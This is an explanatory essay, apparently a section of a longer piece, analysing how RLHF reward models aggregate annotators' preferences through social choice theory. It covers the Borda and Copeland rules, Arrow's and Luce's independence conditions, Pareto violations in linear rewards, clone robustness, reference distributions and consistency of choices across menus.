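This doesn't test the Borda theorem specifically, since many ways of combining the labels would give a result somewhere in between. But it shows that pooling the labels settled a conflict that nobody had explicitly decided how to resolve. As a remedy, the researchers propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. When they used the low end of the range, the best version scored the harmful answer higher for 13.4 per cent of the prompts, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 for the standard model.

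### Which pairs annotators compare

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) warns that the equivalence with the Borda count may fail if annotators compare some pairs more often than others. Each pair then has its own weight, so a response's total depends on which responses it was compared with. In the Condorcet cycle, for example, the three responses no longer tie if annotators compare A with B ten times as often as the other pairs. The fit then puts A about 0.6 above B, with C halfway between them.

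The fit still matches a weighted version of the Borda count if every response is compared against the same mix of rivals. Halpern and colleagues prove this when the developer draws both responses in each comparison from one distribution, such as the outputs of a particular model. The fit then ranks each response by its chance of beating a random rival from that distribution, so common rivals count for more than rare ones.

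This gives the model that generates the responses some influence over the result. In Maskin's first profile, y beats x head to head, but x does better against z. The fit ranks x above y if z makes up more than 10 per cent of the sampled responses, and y above x if it makes up less. A developer could reverse the order by changing how often the model produces z, without any annotator changing their mind.

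### Training without a reward model

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It uses the fact that the policy with the best balance between a high reward and staying close to the reference policy has the form

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^(βr(y)).

Here π(y) is the trained policy's probability of producing y, π_ref(y) is the reference policy's probability of producing y, and β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. The ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) therefore determines the score, and DPO fits the Bradley-Terry model to the logarithms of these ratios. With unlimited data and a fully flexible policy, the derivation above still applies, so the ratios follow the weighted Borda order.

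Stanford's textbook chapter states this result assuming that the pairs come from the reference policy and that the Bradley-Terry model describes people's preferences correctly. If the pairs come from another model, that model's outputs determine how much each rival counts. The second assumption would make the theorem much less interesting, because majorities would then never form a cycle and would always agree with the Borda order. Halpern and colleagues' proof doesn't need that assumption, so the Borda result also holds when people's preferences don't fit the model.

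The chapter also goes too far in concluding that the ratios are proportional to the Borda scores, because its derivation shows only that both rank the responses in the same order. In Maskin's first profile with equal sampling, the Borda scores of x and y are 145 and 110. The ratio for x is 1.7 times the ratio for y when β is 1, and 14 times when β is 5. Strong optimisation can therefore make a response with a modest Borda lead almost certain to be produced. A response with a high ratio can still be rare if the reference policy hardly ever produced it.

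The chapter gives good reasons why deployed systems may depart from the theorem. Developers may collect too many comparisons of long or controversial outputs, and different groups of annotators may judge different pairs.

### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Developers sometimes have several people judge the same pair and keep only the majority's verdict. This replaces P(y, z) with 1 or 0, so the right side of the equation becomes the number of head-to-head contests that y wins. The *Copeland rule* ranks alternatives by this number.

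*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model fitted this way satisfies Pareto and returns the majority ranking whenever there is one. The proof assumes that every annotator ranks all the options and that the scores are unrestricted. In Maskin's first profile, y wins two contests, x wins one and z wins none, so the fit now ranks y first.

The Copeland rule still violates IIA. In the 23-person profile from the previous section, each response wins one contest, so all three tie. If the four people with the ranking CAB move C to the bottom, A wins two contests and B wins one. A then ranks above B, although nobody has changed how they compare the two.

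Xiao and colleagues also use this result to explain why RLHF works well in practice. Usually only one person labels each pair, so every label is already 1 or 0 and the standard fit matches the Copeland rule. If one response wins all its labelled comparisons, the reward model gives it the highest score.

But the response that wins according to the labels may not be the one the majority prefers. Suppose a different randomly chosen person labels each pair in Maskin's first profile. Then x wins both of its contests 45 per cent of the time, while y, the Condorcet winner, wins both of its contests only 30 per cent of the time. The other 25 per cent of the time, the labels form a cycle. The expected number of contests a response wins is the sum, over its rivals, of the share of people who prefer it to each one, so on average single labels reproduce the Borda totals. The theorem therefore explains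 why a reward model can match its dataset, but not why it would match the majority of people.

### Two conditions called independence

In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) criticise RLHF for assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives. They mean a different condition from Arrow's axiom of the same name, so their criticism doesn't contradict the finding that RLHF violates Arrow's axiom. Their condition is usually credited to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. It requires the ratio between the probabilities that someone picks x and y to be the same on every *menu* that contains both, where a menu is the set of alternatives available in one decision.

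| | Arrow's condition | Luce's condition |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | How people rank other alternatives | Which other alternatives are on the menu |
| What stays fixed | The alternatives, and how each person compares x and y | The people and their preferences |
| What must not change | The social comparison of x and y | The ratio of the probabilities of picking x and y |

Bradley-Terry models, and the *logit* models that extend them to longer menus, assume Luce's condition. A logit model gives each alternative y a probability proportional to e^(r(y)), so the ratio of x's probability to y's is e^(r(x) − r(y)), whatever else is on the menu.

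A reward model can satisfy Luce's condition for any one set of scores and still violate Arrow's when the developer refits the scores to changed rankings. With scores fitted to Maskin's first profile, the predicted ratio of x to y is 63 to 37 on every menu, as Luce requires. But those scores also depend on what the annotators said about z. When 45 people move z to the bottom, the developer gets new scores, which put y ahead of x.

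Real choices often violate Luce's condition. In Xu and colleagues' example, a model predicts someone's favourite pet, and half the population prefers dogs while the other half prefers cats. If "feline" is added to the options "dog" and "cat", the dog lovers still choose "dog", but the cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline". The ratio of "dog" to "cat" choices therefore rises from 1 to 2. A logit model that gives all three words equal scores would instead predict that a third of people choose each, which wrongly implies that some dog lovers switch to cats when a synonym is added.

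### How a longer menu can reverse the scores

This mistaken assumption does little harm when annotators compare two responses at a time, but it matters when they pick a favourite from a longer list. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer one type of response and 40 per cent prefer another. If a list contains two responses of the first type and one of the second, the 60 per cent split evenly between their two, and the three responses receive 30, 30 and 40 per cent of the choices. The logit fit then scores the less popular type highest, by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If annotators had instead compared one response of each type, the more popular type would have led by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

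Xu and colleagues prove that this can happen however much data the developer collects. Suppose the base model produces the first type with probability q, and each list contains k responses. In their simplified setting, training drives the policy to the second type whenever the first type's share of supporters is below

(q − q^k) / (1 − q^k − (1 − q)^k).

For two responses this is always one half, so the majority prevails. For longer lists, the required support depends on what the base model produces. If it produces the first type 80 per cent of the time, the figures are:

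| Responses in each list | Support the first type needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 9 | 77% |

As the lists get longer, the figure approaches 80 per cent, which is the first type's share of the model's output. Training is therefore more likely to push a base model away from what most people want if the model already favours it. The same result holds for DPO.

They also tested this with a working reward model, on the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 simulated the annotators. The researchers prompted it to look for an informative answer in 70 per cent of cases, which usually favoured GPT-4's responses, and a concise one in the rest, which usually favoured GPT-3.5's. When each training list had one response from each model, the reward model predicted the choice correctly in about 70 per cent of tests. With three responses from GPT-4 and one from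 GPT-3.5, its accuracy fell below 50 per cent, and it gave higher scores to GPT-3.5's responses. The test used only one prompt and simulated annotators, but the reward model failed in the way the theory predicts.

OpenAI's published method avoids this problem. Xiao and colleagues report that OpenAI asked labellers to rank four to nine responses and then split each ranking into pairs, so the popular type would keep its 60 per cent support in every comparison with the other type. The resulting fit still violates Arrow's independence condition, because it ranks responses by their Borda count.

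Some other methods have problems even with pairs. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the diversity of people's preferences, scores each response by the logarithm of the probability the policy gives it. In Xu and colleagues' example, 60 per cent of people prefer the first of two types of response, which can be written in ten equivalent ways. If the second type can also be written in ten ways, the policy produces the first type 60 per cent of the time, as intended. If the second type can be written in 100 ways, the figure falls to 13 per cent.

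### How everyone's preference can lose

So far, we have assumed that the reward model can give each response any score. But a useful reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen, so it must calculate scores from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern et al., 2024) studies linear rewards, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. It proves that fitting a linear reward with the Bradley-Terry loss, or almost any other convex loss function, can violate Pareto, meaning that the reward model can score response A below response B even when every annotator prefers A.

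Their counterexample uses two features, which we can call detail and warmth:

| Response | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.02 |

Two-thirds of the annotators value detail and warmth equally, so they rank the first three responses A, B, C. The other third dislike detail and don't care about warmth, so they rank them C, B, A. The best-fitting scores for A, B and C are evenly spaced, at about 0.94, 0.47 and 0. A linear reward can produce these scores only if it gives detail a weight of 0.47 and warmth zero.

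D is almost a copy of C, with slightly less detail and slightly more warmth. The first group prefers D to C because the gain in warmth outweighs the loss of detail. The second group prefers D because it has less detail. But the reward model ignores warmth, so it gives D a score just below C's. (The full counterexample also includes near-copies of A and B, so that the extra comparisons hardly change the weights.)

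If the model could score each response separately, it would put D above C, since the Borda count satisfies Pareto. But a linear reward has only two weights, one for detail and one for warmth, and the comparisons between A, B and C determine both. The result also goes against the majority, because two-thirds of the annotators share a ranking that equal weights would have reproduced.

Majority labels don't solve this problem. Ge and colleagues prove that if the output has to be a linear reward, any rule that considers only which response the majority preferred in each pair must sometimes violate Pareto. Their solution builds the ranking from the top, trying responses in Copeland order and accepting one only if a linear reward could rank it next without violating Pareto. This method satisfies Pareto and returns the majority ranking whenever a linear reward can represent it, but it assumes that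 a linear reward can also represent each annotator's ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports an incorrect value in the proof of the original impossibility theorem but says that correcting it leaves the theorem intact.

### Bigger models, better data or exceptions

A neural reward model is linear only in its last layer, which adds up features computed by the earlier layers. If developers train those layers too, the features can change, and this flexibility might let the model satisfy Pareto.

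*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that a more flexible reward model does not by itself guarantee Pareto. The axiom can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights. The paper's polynomial counterexamples need more responses as the degree rises, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10.

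Hollender and Kraiczy apply the result to training methods that use written principles, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, by treating each principle as a voter. One response could then be both more helpful and less toxic than another and still receive a lower reward. They think the Pareto axiom matters more here, because a few principles will agree on a comparison more often than a large group of annotators.

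They attribute this to disagreement among annotators, which limits how large the weights can be. If some annotators prefer A to B and others prefer B to A, a very large gap between the two scores fits one group's answers badly. The total weight is therefore limited, and most of it goes to comparisons that are common or involve large differences. A small difference that everyone cares about, like the one between C and D, may get almost no weight.

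This suggests changing the data instead of the model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward satisfies Pareto, under some further assumptions, if the differences between compared responses all have the same size and point equally often in every direction of the feature space. The guarantee extends to responses outside the training data, though the reward can still contradict majority rankings. A language model may represent a response with thousands of features, so real data could only approximate this condition. But the result is a reason to collect more comparisons like C against D, or to weight them more heavily.

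Nasipuri and colleagues instead allow exceptions to the linear formula by adding a separate correction, or *slack*, to each response's score. They look for the smallest total slack that satisfies the axioms. Suppose three responses have a single feature, with values of 0 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c. A linear reward can rank them only c, b, a or a, b, c. To get b, c, a, the developer can give the feature a weight of 1 and add 1.001 to b's score. When majorities form a cycle, the method drops enough majority comparisons to break the cycle but never drops a unanimous one.

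The corrections apply only to responses that annotators have already ranked. A new response gets only the linear score, which may violate the axioms again. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset of real people's preferences, the linear part alone produced 16.12 per cent fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry model, so most of the violations remained.

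*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of the field, notes that training objectives can implement the Borda count even when their designers intend to be neutral about how to combine preferences. Developers have in effect given up IIA without deciding to, though they get a complete, transitive ranking in return. Violating Pareto brings no such benefit. The violation comes from the limited form of the reward model and the choice of comparisons, and developers can reduce it without settling which of Arrow's axioms to give up.

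## What goes wrong when the possible outputs have no fixed list?

An election starts with a list of candidates, but a language model can write far more responses to a prompt than anyone could list, and annotators compare only a small sample of them. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes how far this is from the usual setting of voting theory. Each annotator sees few responses, and few annotators see any given response. The reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared.

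Without a fixed list of outputs, a rule compares whichever responses the developer happened to sample. If the rule violates IIA, how society ranks two of those responses can depend on which others were sampled. A rule that satisfies IIA avoids this problem, but if it also avoids cycles, it generally gives someone a veto when there are more possible outputs than people.

### Five people and three colours

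*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* uses five people's rankings of three colours to illustrate the problem. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. If the developer samples only red and blue, blue wins 3 to 2.

When green is added, red gains five points because everyone prefers red to green. Blue gains only three because three people prefer it to green. The Borda scores are now 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green, so red wins.

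Suppose the sample contains k copies of green, such as "green", "the colour green" and "I like green". Red scores 2 + 5k and blue scores 3 + 3k:

| Copies of green | Red | Blue | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | Blue |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | Red |
| 2 | 12 | 9 | Red |
| 10 | 52 | 33 | Red |

Red's lead is 2k − 1, so it grows with every copy, even though three of the five people still prefer blue. With enough copies, even a 98 to 2 majority like the one in the Borda count section would lose.

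Copies of red and blue matter too, so what counts is how much of the sample is green. Let r, b and g be the shares of red, blue and green, and count a comparison between two copies of the same colour as a tie. The average support for each colour against a random member of the sample is then

red: 0.5r + 0.4b + g

blue: 0.6r + 0.5b + 0.6g.

Since r + b = 1 − g, red's lead is 0.5g − 0.1. Red leads if green makes up more than 20 per cent of the sample, and blue leads if green makes up less.

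A developer can end up on the wrong side of that threshold by chance. Suppose the model answers "green" 10 per cent of the time, so blue should lead. If the developer scores red and blue against only ten sampled answers, there is a 7 per cent chance that three or more are green, which puts red ahead, and a 19 per cent chance that exactly two are green, which produces a tie. With 100 sampled answers, the chance that red leads falls below 0.1 per cent.

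### Which comparisons are safe

Some pairs of responses keep the same order whatever the sample contains. Let P(x, z) be the share of people who prefer x to z, with P(x, x) = ½. If P(x, z) is at least as large as P(y, z) for every possible response z, then x scores at least as high as y in every sample. If x does better against one response and y does better against another, then x scores higher in samples made up mostly of the first response, and y in samples made up mostly of the second.

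x can be safely ahead of y only if at least half of people prefer x to y, as setting z to y shows. This is not sufficient, because x must also do at least as well as y against everything else. A majority prefers blue to red, but blue does worse than red against green, so the order of blue and red depends on the sample. Both are safely ahead of green.

Sampling can't reverse a unanimous preference, for the same reason that the Borda count satisfies Pareto. If everyone prefers one output to another, each person gives it more points, so its total is higher. Sampling can change how two outputs are ranked only when people disagree about them, which is also when the choice of aggregation rule matters.

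### Near-copies

Conitzer and colleagues think that chatbots may quite commonly give almost the same answer twice. They point out that the Borda count badly violates *independence of clones*, the condition that adding a clone, or near-duplicate, of one alternative should not change whether any of the others wins, or which one does.

They illustrate the condition with a group choosing a restaurant. Fifty-two per cent prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, but someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If its supporters split evenly between the floors, the Indian restaurant wins under plurality rule with 48 per cent.

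Under the Borda count, adding a copy of an option can help the original. Suppose 52 people out of 100 prefer an Indian restaurant to either floor of a Chinese restaurant, and everyone prefers the Chinese restaurant's upper floor to its lower floor. The Indian restaurant scores 2 × 52 = 104. The upper floor scores 48 against the Indian restaurant and 100 against the lower floor, for a total of 148. Similarly, a chatbot response can gain from slightly worse versions of itself, such as the same text with a spelling mistake, but only if annotators notice the difference. If people chose between the two floors at random, the upper floor would score only 98 and the Indian restaurant would win.

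*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) adapts independence of clones to RLHF. It represents each response as a point in a space of features, such as the numerical *embedding* that a language model computes from a text. Two responses are *approximate clones* if their points are close together. The paper assumes that a small move in this space changes each person's opinion of a response only slightly.

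The condition *robustness to approximate clones* applies when the data contains the true share of support for every pair. For any tolerance δ, there must be a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes no existing score by more than δ and gives the new response a score within δ of the score of the response it resembles. This requires more than independence of clones, which protects only the winner, but less than full independence from the sample, because it covers only near-copies.

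The standard Bradley-Terry fit fails the condition. In the counterexample, 40 per cent of annotators tend to rank three responses a, b, c, another 30 per cent c, a, b, and the remaining 30 per cent b, c, a. They make mistakes, choosing their favourite over their second choice about 91 per cent of the time. The resulting support, counting a half for comparing a response with itself, is:

| Response | Against a | Against b | Against c | Total | Total with a copy of c |
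|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The copy of c adds 0.64 to b but only 0.45 to a, so b overtakes a. A developer could remove exact copies by merging their data, but that would miss a copy with one adjective changed.

### Weighting by distance

To solve this, Procaccia and colleagues give each sampled response a weight equal to the share of the feature space that lies closer to it than to any other sampled response. They then multiply each comparison in the Bradley-Terry loss by the weights of the two responses.

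In one example, three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square with sides of length 1 get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third response's weight falls to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395, but this uneven split hardly matters because people compare the two with other responses in almost the same way. The closer the copy is to the original, the less the other weights change.

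The weighted fit is provably robust to approximate clones. It ranks responses by their weighted average support, so it is still a version of the Borda count. In the colour example, extra copies of green would now have little effect, but the first green could still put red ahead. Blue would lead only if green's part of the space had a weight below 20 per cent.

Procaccia and colleagues also tested both fits on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions that each focused on food, art or romance, then acted as the simulated annotators. The researchers instructed 40 per cent of these annotators to prefer romance, then art, then food; 30 per cent to prefer food, then romance, then art; and 30 per cent to prefer art, then food, then romance. A second dataset added a fourth topic, "restaurants", which nearly duplicates food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons.

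The standard fit gave romance the highest average score on the first dataset and art the highest on the second. The weighted fit gave each topic about the same score on both datasets and ranked romance first.

The Borda count predicts this result. If the simulated annotators follow their instructions exactly, romance has more support than art as long as food makes up less than 40 per cent of the sample. Food was a third of the first dataset, but food and restaurants together were half of the second.

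The experiment used one prompt and simulated annotators, and the researchers added the near-copies deliberately. They acknowledge that it doesn't show how common clones are in practice. Their theory assumes many comparisons of each pair, but each description in the experiment appeared in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as a single alternative, which would provide more comparisons per alternative.

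The assumption that similar texts have similar value is more troubling. "Take two tablets" and "take twelve tablets" may have similar embeddings, but one could be good advice and the other fatal. People would rank the two very differently against other responses, so dividing weight unevenly between them could affect the result.

### Does Maskin's defence still work?

Maskin argues that relaxing IIA to MIIA is both necessary and sufficient to account for how strongly people prefer one alternative to another. The evidence for how strongly a person prefers x to y is the number of alternatives they rank between the two. That number has no fixed value when the list of alternatives is open.

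In the colour example, the two people who prefer red to blue rank k greens between them, so each adds k + 1 points to red's lead. The three who prefer blue rank nothing between the two colours, so each takes away one point. Red therefore leads by 2(k + 1) − 3 = 2k − 1. But k is the number of greens in the sample, which has nothing to do with how much anyone likes red or blue. If the list contained every possible response, the number ranked between almost any two would be astronomically large.

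A developer can replace the number with a share. Someone's score for x becomes the chance that they prefer it to a random output of the model, counting ties as a half. The strength of their preference for x over y is the share of the model's outputs that they rank between the two, plus half the shares of x and y. This works without a list, but it measures how common the outputs in between are, not how much the person cares.

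Suppose a user asks about a dangerous chemical procedure. The model gives a partial answer 97 per cent of the time, refuses 2 per cent, and gives full instructions 1 per cent. Most annotators rank the partial answer first, refusal second and full instructions last. A minority rank full instructions first, the partial answer second and refusal last.

The gap between refusal and full instructions is only 1.5 per cent of the output for someone in the majority, but 98.5 per cent for someone in the minority. So full instructions score higher than refusal if the minority is more than 1.5 per cent of annotators. If the model refused half the time and gave partial answers 49 per cent of the time, the minority would have to exceed 25.5 per cent for this to happen. The partial answer scores highest in both cases, but which of the other two the reward model scores higher can depend on how often an earlier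 version of the model refused. The measure would treat the majority's preference as weak even if they thought the instructions could kill someone.

Maskin's assumption of exchangeability is more plausible when x, y and z are independent draws from the same model and nobody has read them, because we then have no reason to treat one differently from another. In that case, if someone ranks z between x and y, this is evidence, on average, of a larger gap between x and y. The assumption is doubtful if the responses come from different models or if somebody planted some of them, and weaker still once the developer has read them.

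### Stating a reference distribution

The dependence on the sample is easier to live with if the developer fixes it in advance. A *reference distribution* μ is a stated set of responses with stated frequencies. The developer scores each response by its average support against them:

s(x) = Σ μ(z) P(x, z), summed over the reference responses z.

This score doesn't change when the model produces new responses or repeats old ones. The developer can also score a new response on its own by asking people to compare it with draws from μ.

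The rule still violates IIA. Suppose μ gives each colour a weight of one third, so red leads blue by 0.63 to 0.57. If the two people who prefer red decide that green is their least favourite colour, blue's score rises to 0.70 and it overtakes red, although nobody has changed how they rank red against blue. With the repair, the result no longer depends on which responses happen to be sampled, but it still depends on people's opinions of the reference responses.

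The obvious choice for μ is the current model's output distribution, because it covers responses that users might see. Developers already do something close to this when they draw both responses in each comparison from that model. But the training target then depends partly on what the model already tends to produce, as in the chemistry example. If the developer updates μ after each round of training, the target also changes. Suppose green starts at 30 per cent, so red wins the first round. The trained model then answers "red" almost every time, green falls below 20 per cent, and blue wins the second round. In a Condorcet cycle, the process may never settle, because each round can favour the response that beats the previous winner.

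Procaccia and colleagues in effect choose a uniform distribution over a region of feature space. This avoids favouring responses that the model happens to repeat, but someone still has to choose the features and the region. In the Paris experiment, they tried a cube, which they acknowledge may include many points that don't correspond to reasonable answers, and a region close to the observed responses. Romance came first with both. With the idealised annotators, a region in which food had more than 40 per cent of the weight would have put art above romance. The published version of their paper notes that Berriaud and Wattenhofer independently proposed a different weighting scheme, so even the aim of resisting clones doesn't determine the weights.

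A developer who chose μ after seeing the comparisons could settle any one unsafe pair in either direction. It would be better to choose μ before collecting the comparisons, and to publish it with a list of important pairs whose order changes under other reasonable choices. The choice could also go to an outside panel. Its decision would be political as well as technical, because on a divisive question the frequency of each view in μ affects which answer ranks first.

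### Restating the axioms

Dai and Fleisig argue that RLHF research has focused on how to generalise from known preferences to new outputs and has neglected how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. They think axioms from voting theory can help with the second problem, but only if the axioms are changed to apply to scores instead of winners and to distinguish the responses and people in the training data from those outside it.

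In this model, each alternative is a prompt together with its response, since one reward model has to score them all. A person's value for an alternative is a weighted sum of its features, and the weights vary across the population. Unanimity here requires that if everyone in the population values a above a′ by more than ε, the score of a must exceed the score of a′ by more than ε. This condition covers responses and people that are missing from the data, so a developer can't confirm it by checking the training comparisons.

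Their version of Condorcet consistency is less successful. It requires a to score higher than a′ if the population's *average* value for a is higher, which they describe as capturing the idea of majority preference. But averages and majorities can disagree. If 60 people gain 1 from having a instead of a′ and 40 people lose 2, the average change is −0.2, so the axiom puts a′ first even though 60 per cent prefer a. The condition is utilitarian. Its advantage is that averages never form a cycle, but comparisons may not reveal those averages, as Halpern and colleagues showed for populations with identical win rates. Procaccia and colleagues prove a related result, that when annotators make mistakes, any algorithm's estimate of the average values can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount, even with unlimited comparisons of two responses.

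Dai and Fleisig suggest that some axioms may not carry over at all. A ban on ties, for example, has no clear meaning when the aim isn't to choose one winner. They also consider strategic voting less pressing when there are very many alternatives and the output is a set of scores. That may be true of individual annotators, but in the colour example, someone who can add responses to the dataset can manipulate the result by adding greens to put red ahead, even if every annotator answers honestly.

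They do not restate IIA, which needs restating more than most of the axioms. If nobody has compared x and y, a reward model has to infer their order from comparisons of other responses. This is harmless, because those comparisons serve only as evidence about what people think of x and y. IIA should instead rule out a change in the order of x and y when people's opinions of those two stay the same. For an open list, it should do so both when people's opinions of other responses change and when the developer samples different other responses. The standard fit violates this condition in both cases. A fixed reference distribution deals with changes in sampling, and clone robustness deals with only those changes in sampling that involve near-copies.

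### What the Kemeny rule avoids

In the colour example, the Kemeny rule ranks blue first however many greens the sample contains, because majorities prefer blue to both red and green. This protection is limited if no response beats all the others. *Jackpot!* says that a Condorcet winner seems unlikely among all possible texts and suggests looking instead at the *Smith set*, the smallest group of alternatives in which every member beats every alternative outside the group by a majority. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, the Smith set might contain many good summaries, none of which beats all the others.

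The Kemeny rule ranks everything in the Smith set above everything outside it, by the same swapping argument that shows a Condorcet winner comes first. Local independence means that the order within this top block doesn't depend on what ranks below it. Ties aside, adding any number of responses that lose to every member of the Smith set therefore can't change how the rule orders the members. Under the Borda count, such additions can change the order, which is why adding green could affect the choice between red and blue.

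Which responses are sampled can still change the winner within the Smith set. In Procaccia and colleagues' example, *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, so all three belong to the set. If one is missing from the sample, the winner is *a* without *c*, *b* without *a*, and *c* without *b*. With all three present, the Kemeny rule ranks *a* first. It still does with two copies of *c*, which is enough to change the Borda winner, but with three copies it switches to *b*. Ranked Pairs and Split Cycle would still leave *a* unbeaten.

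These rules also need more data. A thousand responses form 499,500 pairs, and the developer has to know which response the majority prefers in each. Single labels are enough to estimate Borda totals, but they provide little evidence about the majority on any particular pair. The developer could estimate those majorities with a second model that predicts how people would compare any two responses.

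## Does an AI need one ranking that holds for every menu?

Maskin explains that Arrow regarded the social ranking as a contingency plan, so that society can take the next alternative if the top one turns out to be impossible. A chatbot needs such a plan even though it gives one answer at a time, because its top-ranked response may be unavailable. A safety filter may block it, or it may rely on a web search when the search tool is down. A developer who generates four drafts and shows the user one can choose only from those four.

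A single complete, transitive ranking determines the choice from every such menu in advance. But a system could also choose sensibly from each menu without basing all its choices on a single ranking, and allowing this is another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result.

### Prompts and menus

People who say that the right answer depends on context may mean that it depends on the prompt. Suppose two users have the same dispute with their landlords, but one user's landlord is also her brother. Annotators might rank a firm letter first for one user and last for the other. This violates neither transitivity nor IIA, even if the letters are word for word the same, because a letter to a stranger and a letter to a brother are different alternatives.

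In training, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts which one they prefer using only the difference between the responses' scores. A developer could therefore add 5 to every score for one prompt without changing any prediction.

A change of menu affects only which responses are available. The prompt, the possible responses and people's opinions of them stay the same. The axioms are relevant here because it is fair to ask why losing one response should affect the choice between two others.

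### Gibbard on independence and fixity

Gibbard traced Arrow's result mainly to two requirements about menus. *Independence* requires the social choice to ignore people's preferences about unavailable alternatives. *Fixity* requires the choice from every menu to be determined by a single social preference that doesn't depend on what is available.

Independence and fixity together imply IIA. When only x and y are available, independence makes the choice depend only on how people compare those two. The social preference behind that choice also governs every other menu, by fixity. So the social comparison of x and y can't depend on anyone's opinion of z, even when z is available. If the social preference must also be transitive, Arrow's theorem follows. If only strict preference must be transitive, the result is an oligarchy.

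Gibbard held that Arrow's argument for independence undermines any rationale for fixity, the requirement that society compare x and y the same way on every menu. On one reading, independence is attractive because opinions about impossible options seem irrelevant. But when z becomes possible, opinions about z become relevant, and they might properly affect how society compares x and y. Someone who thinks that the relevant information depends on the menu therefore has little reason to insist on fixity.

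*Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2002) describes a version of Arrow's theorem for rules that choose one or more alternatives from each menu, without requiring a social ranking. It replaces social ordering with *Arrow's Choice Axiom*. Under this axiom, if some of the alternatives a rule chooses from a menu are also on a smaller menu contained in it, the rule must choose exactly those from the smaller menu. When preferences are unrestricted and the rule must handle every menu of two or three alternatives, this axiom conflicts with independence, Pareto and non-dictatorship.

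This version would not apply to a system that always chooses from exactly four drafts, because the axiom only restricts choices when one menu contains another, and no menu of four contains a different menu of four. But the problem could return if a filter removed a draft from some of the menus.

### Broad and narrow Borda

Amartya Sen distinguished two ways to use the Borda count when some alternatives are unavailable. The *broad* version scores every alternative on the full list and picks the available one with the highest score. The *narrow* version deletes the unavailable alternatives from everyone's ranking and recalculates the scores.

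Maskin's example shows the difference. In the first profile, 45 people rank the responses x, z, y and 55 rank them y, x, z. In the second, the 45 people move z to the bottom.

| Profile | Available | Broad Borda picks | Narrow Borda picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | x, y, z | x | x |
| First | x, y | x | y |
| Second | x, y, z | y | y |
| Second | x, y | y | y |

When only x and y are available, broad Borda picks x at the first profile and y at the second, although people have changed their minds only about z. It therefore violates independence. Narrow Borda picks y from this menu at both profiles, but at the first profile it picks x when z is also available, so it violates fixity.

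A standard reward model works like broad Borda, because the developer fits one set of scores to the sampled responses and uses them for every menu. To use narrow Borda, a developer could instead generate four drafts, predict how many people would prefer each draft to each of the others, and add up the results.

Within each menu, narrow Borda keeps the usual merits of the Borda count, and nobody has a veto. But its rankings for different menus can disagree, sometimes badly. When there are many options, the winner from the full menu can lose on all but one of the smaller menus that contain it. There must be at least one exception, because a Borda winner can't lose to every rival head to head.

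Maskin's argument for the Borda count supports only the broad version, because z's position in people's rankings is equally good evidence of how strongly they prefer x to y whether or not z is blocked. If the 45 people in the first profile really dislike y, they dislike it just as much when z is blocked, so there is no reason to discard how they ranked z.

A language model has no full list of possible responses, so the broad version can use the fixed reference distribution from the previous section. Choices are then consistent across menus, but opinions about the reference responses affect every choice.

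### How much consistency do choices need?

Arrow's Choice Axiom is stricter than most systems need. A weaker condition, *contraction consistency*, requires that a response chosen from a menu, alone or in a tie, still be chosen when other responses are removed. Narrow Borda violates this when it picks x from the full menu but y when the menu contains only x and y.

*Path independence*, which Charles Plott introduced in 1973, concerns choices that a system makes in stages. It requires

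C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)).

So a developer can split a thousand drafts into batches, keep the best from each batch, and compare the survivors, without affecting the result.

Suppose a rule has a fixed social preference and always chooses the unbeaten responses on the menu. Full transitivity guarantees Arrow's Choice Axiom. The weaker kinds of preference guarantee less:

| Social preference | Contraction consistency | Path independence | Arrow's Choice Axiom |
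|---|---|---|---|
| Fully transitive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quasi-transitive | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Acyclic | Yes | Not always | Not always |

Contraction consistency holds in all three rows because removing responses can't create a new one that beats x. Path independence requires strict preference to be transitive. If a batch then eliminates w, some survivor v beats w and everything w would have beaten later, so eliminating w doesn't change the final choice.

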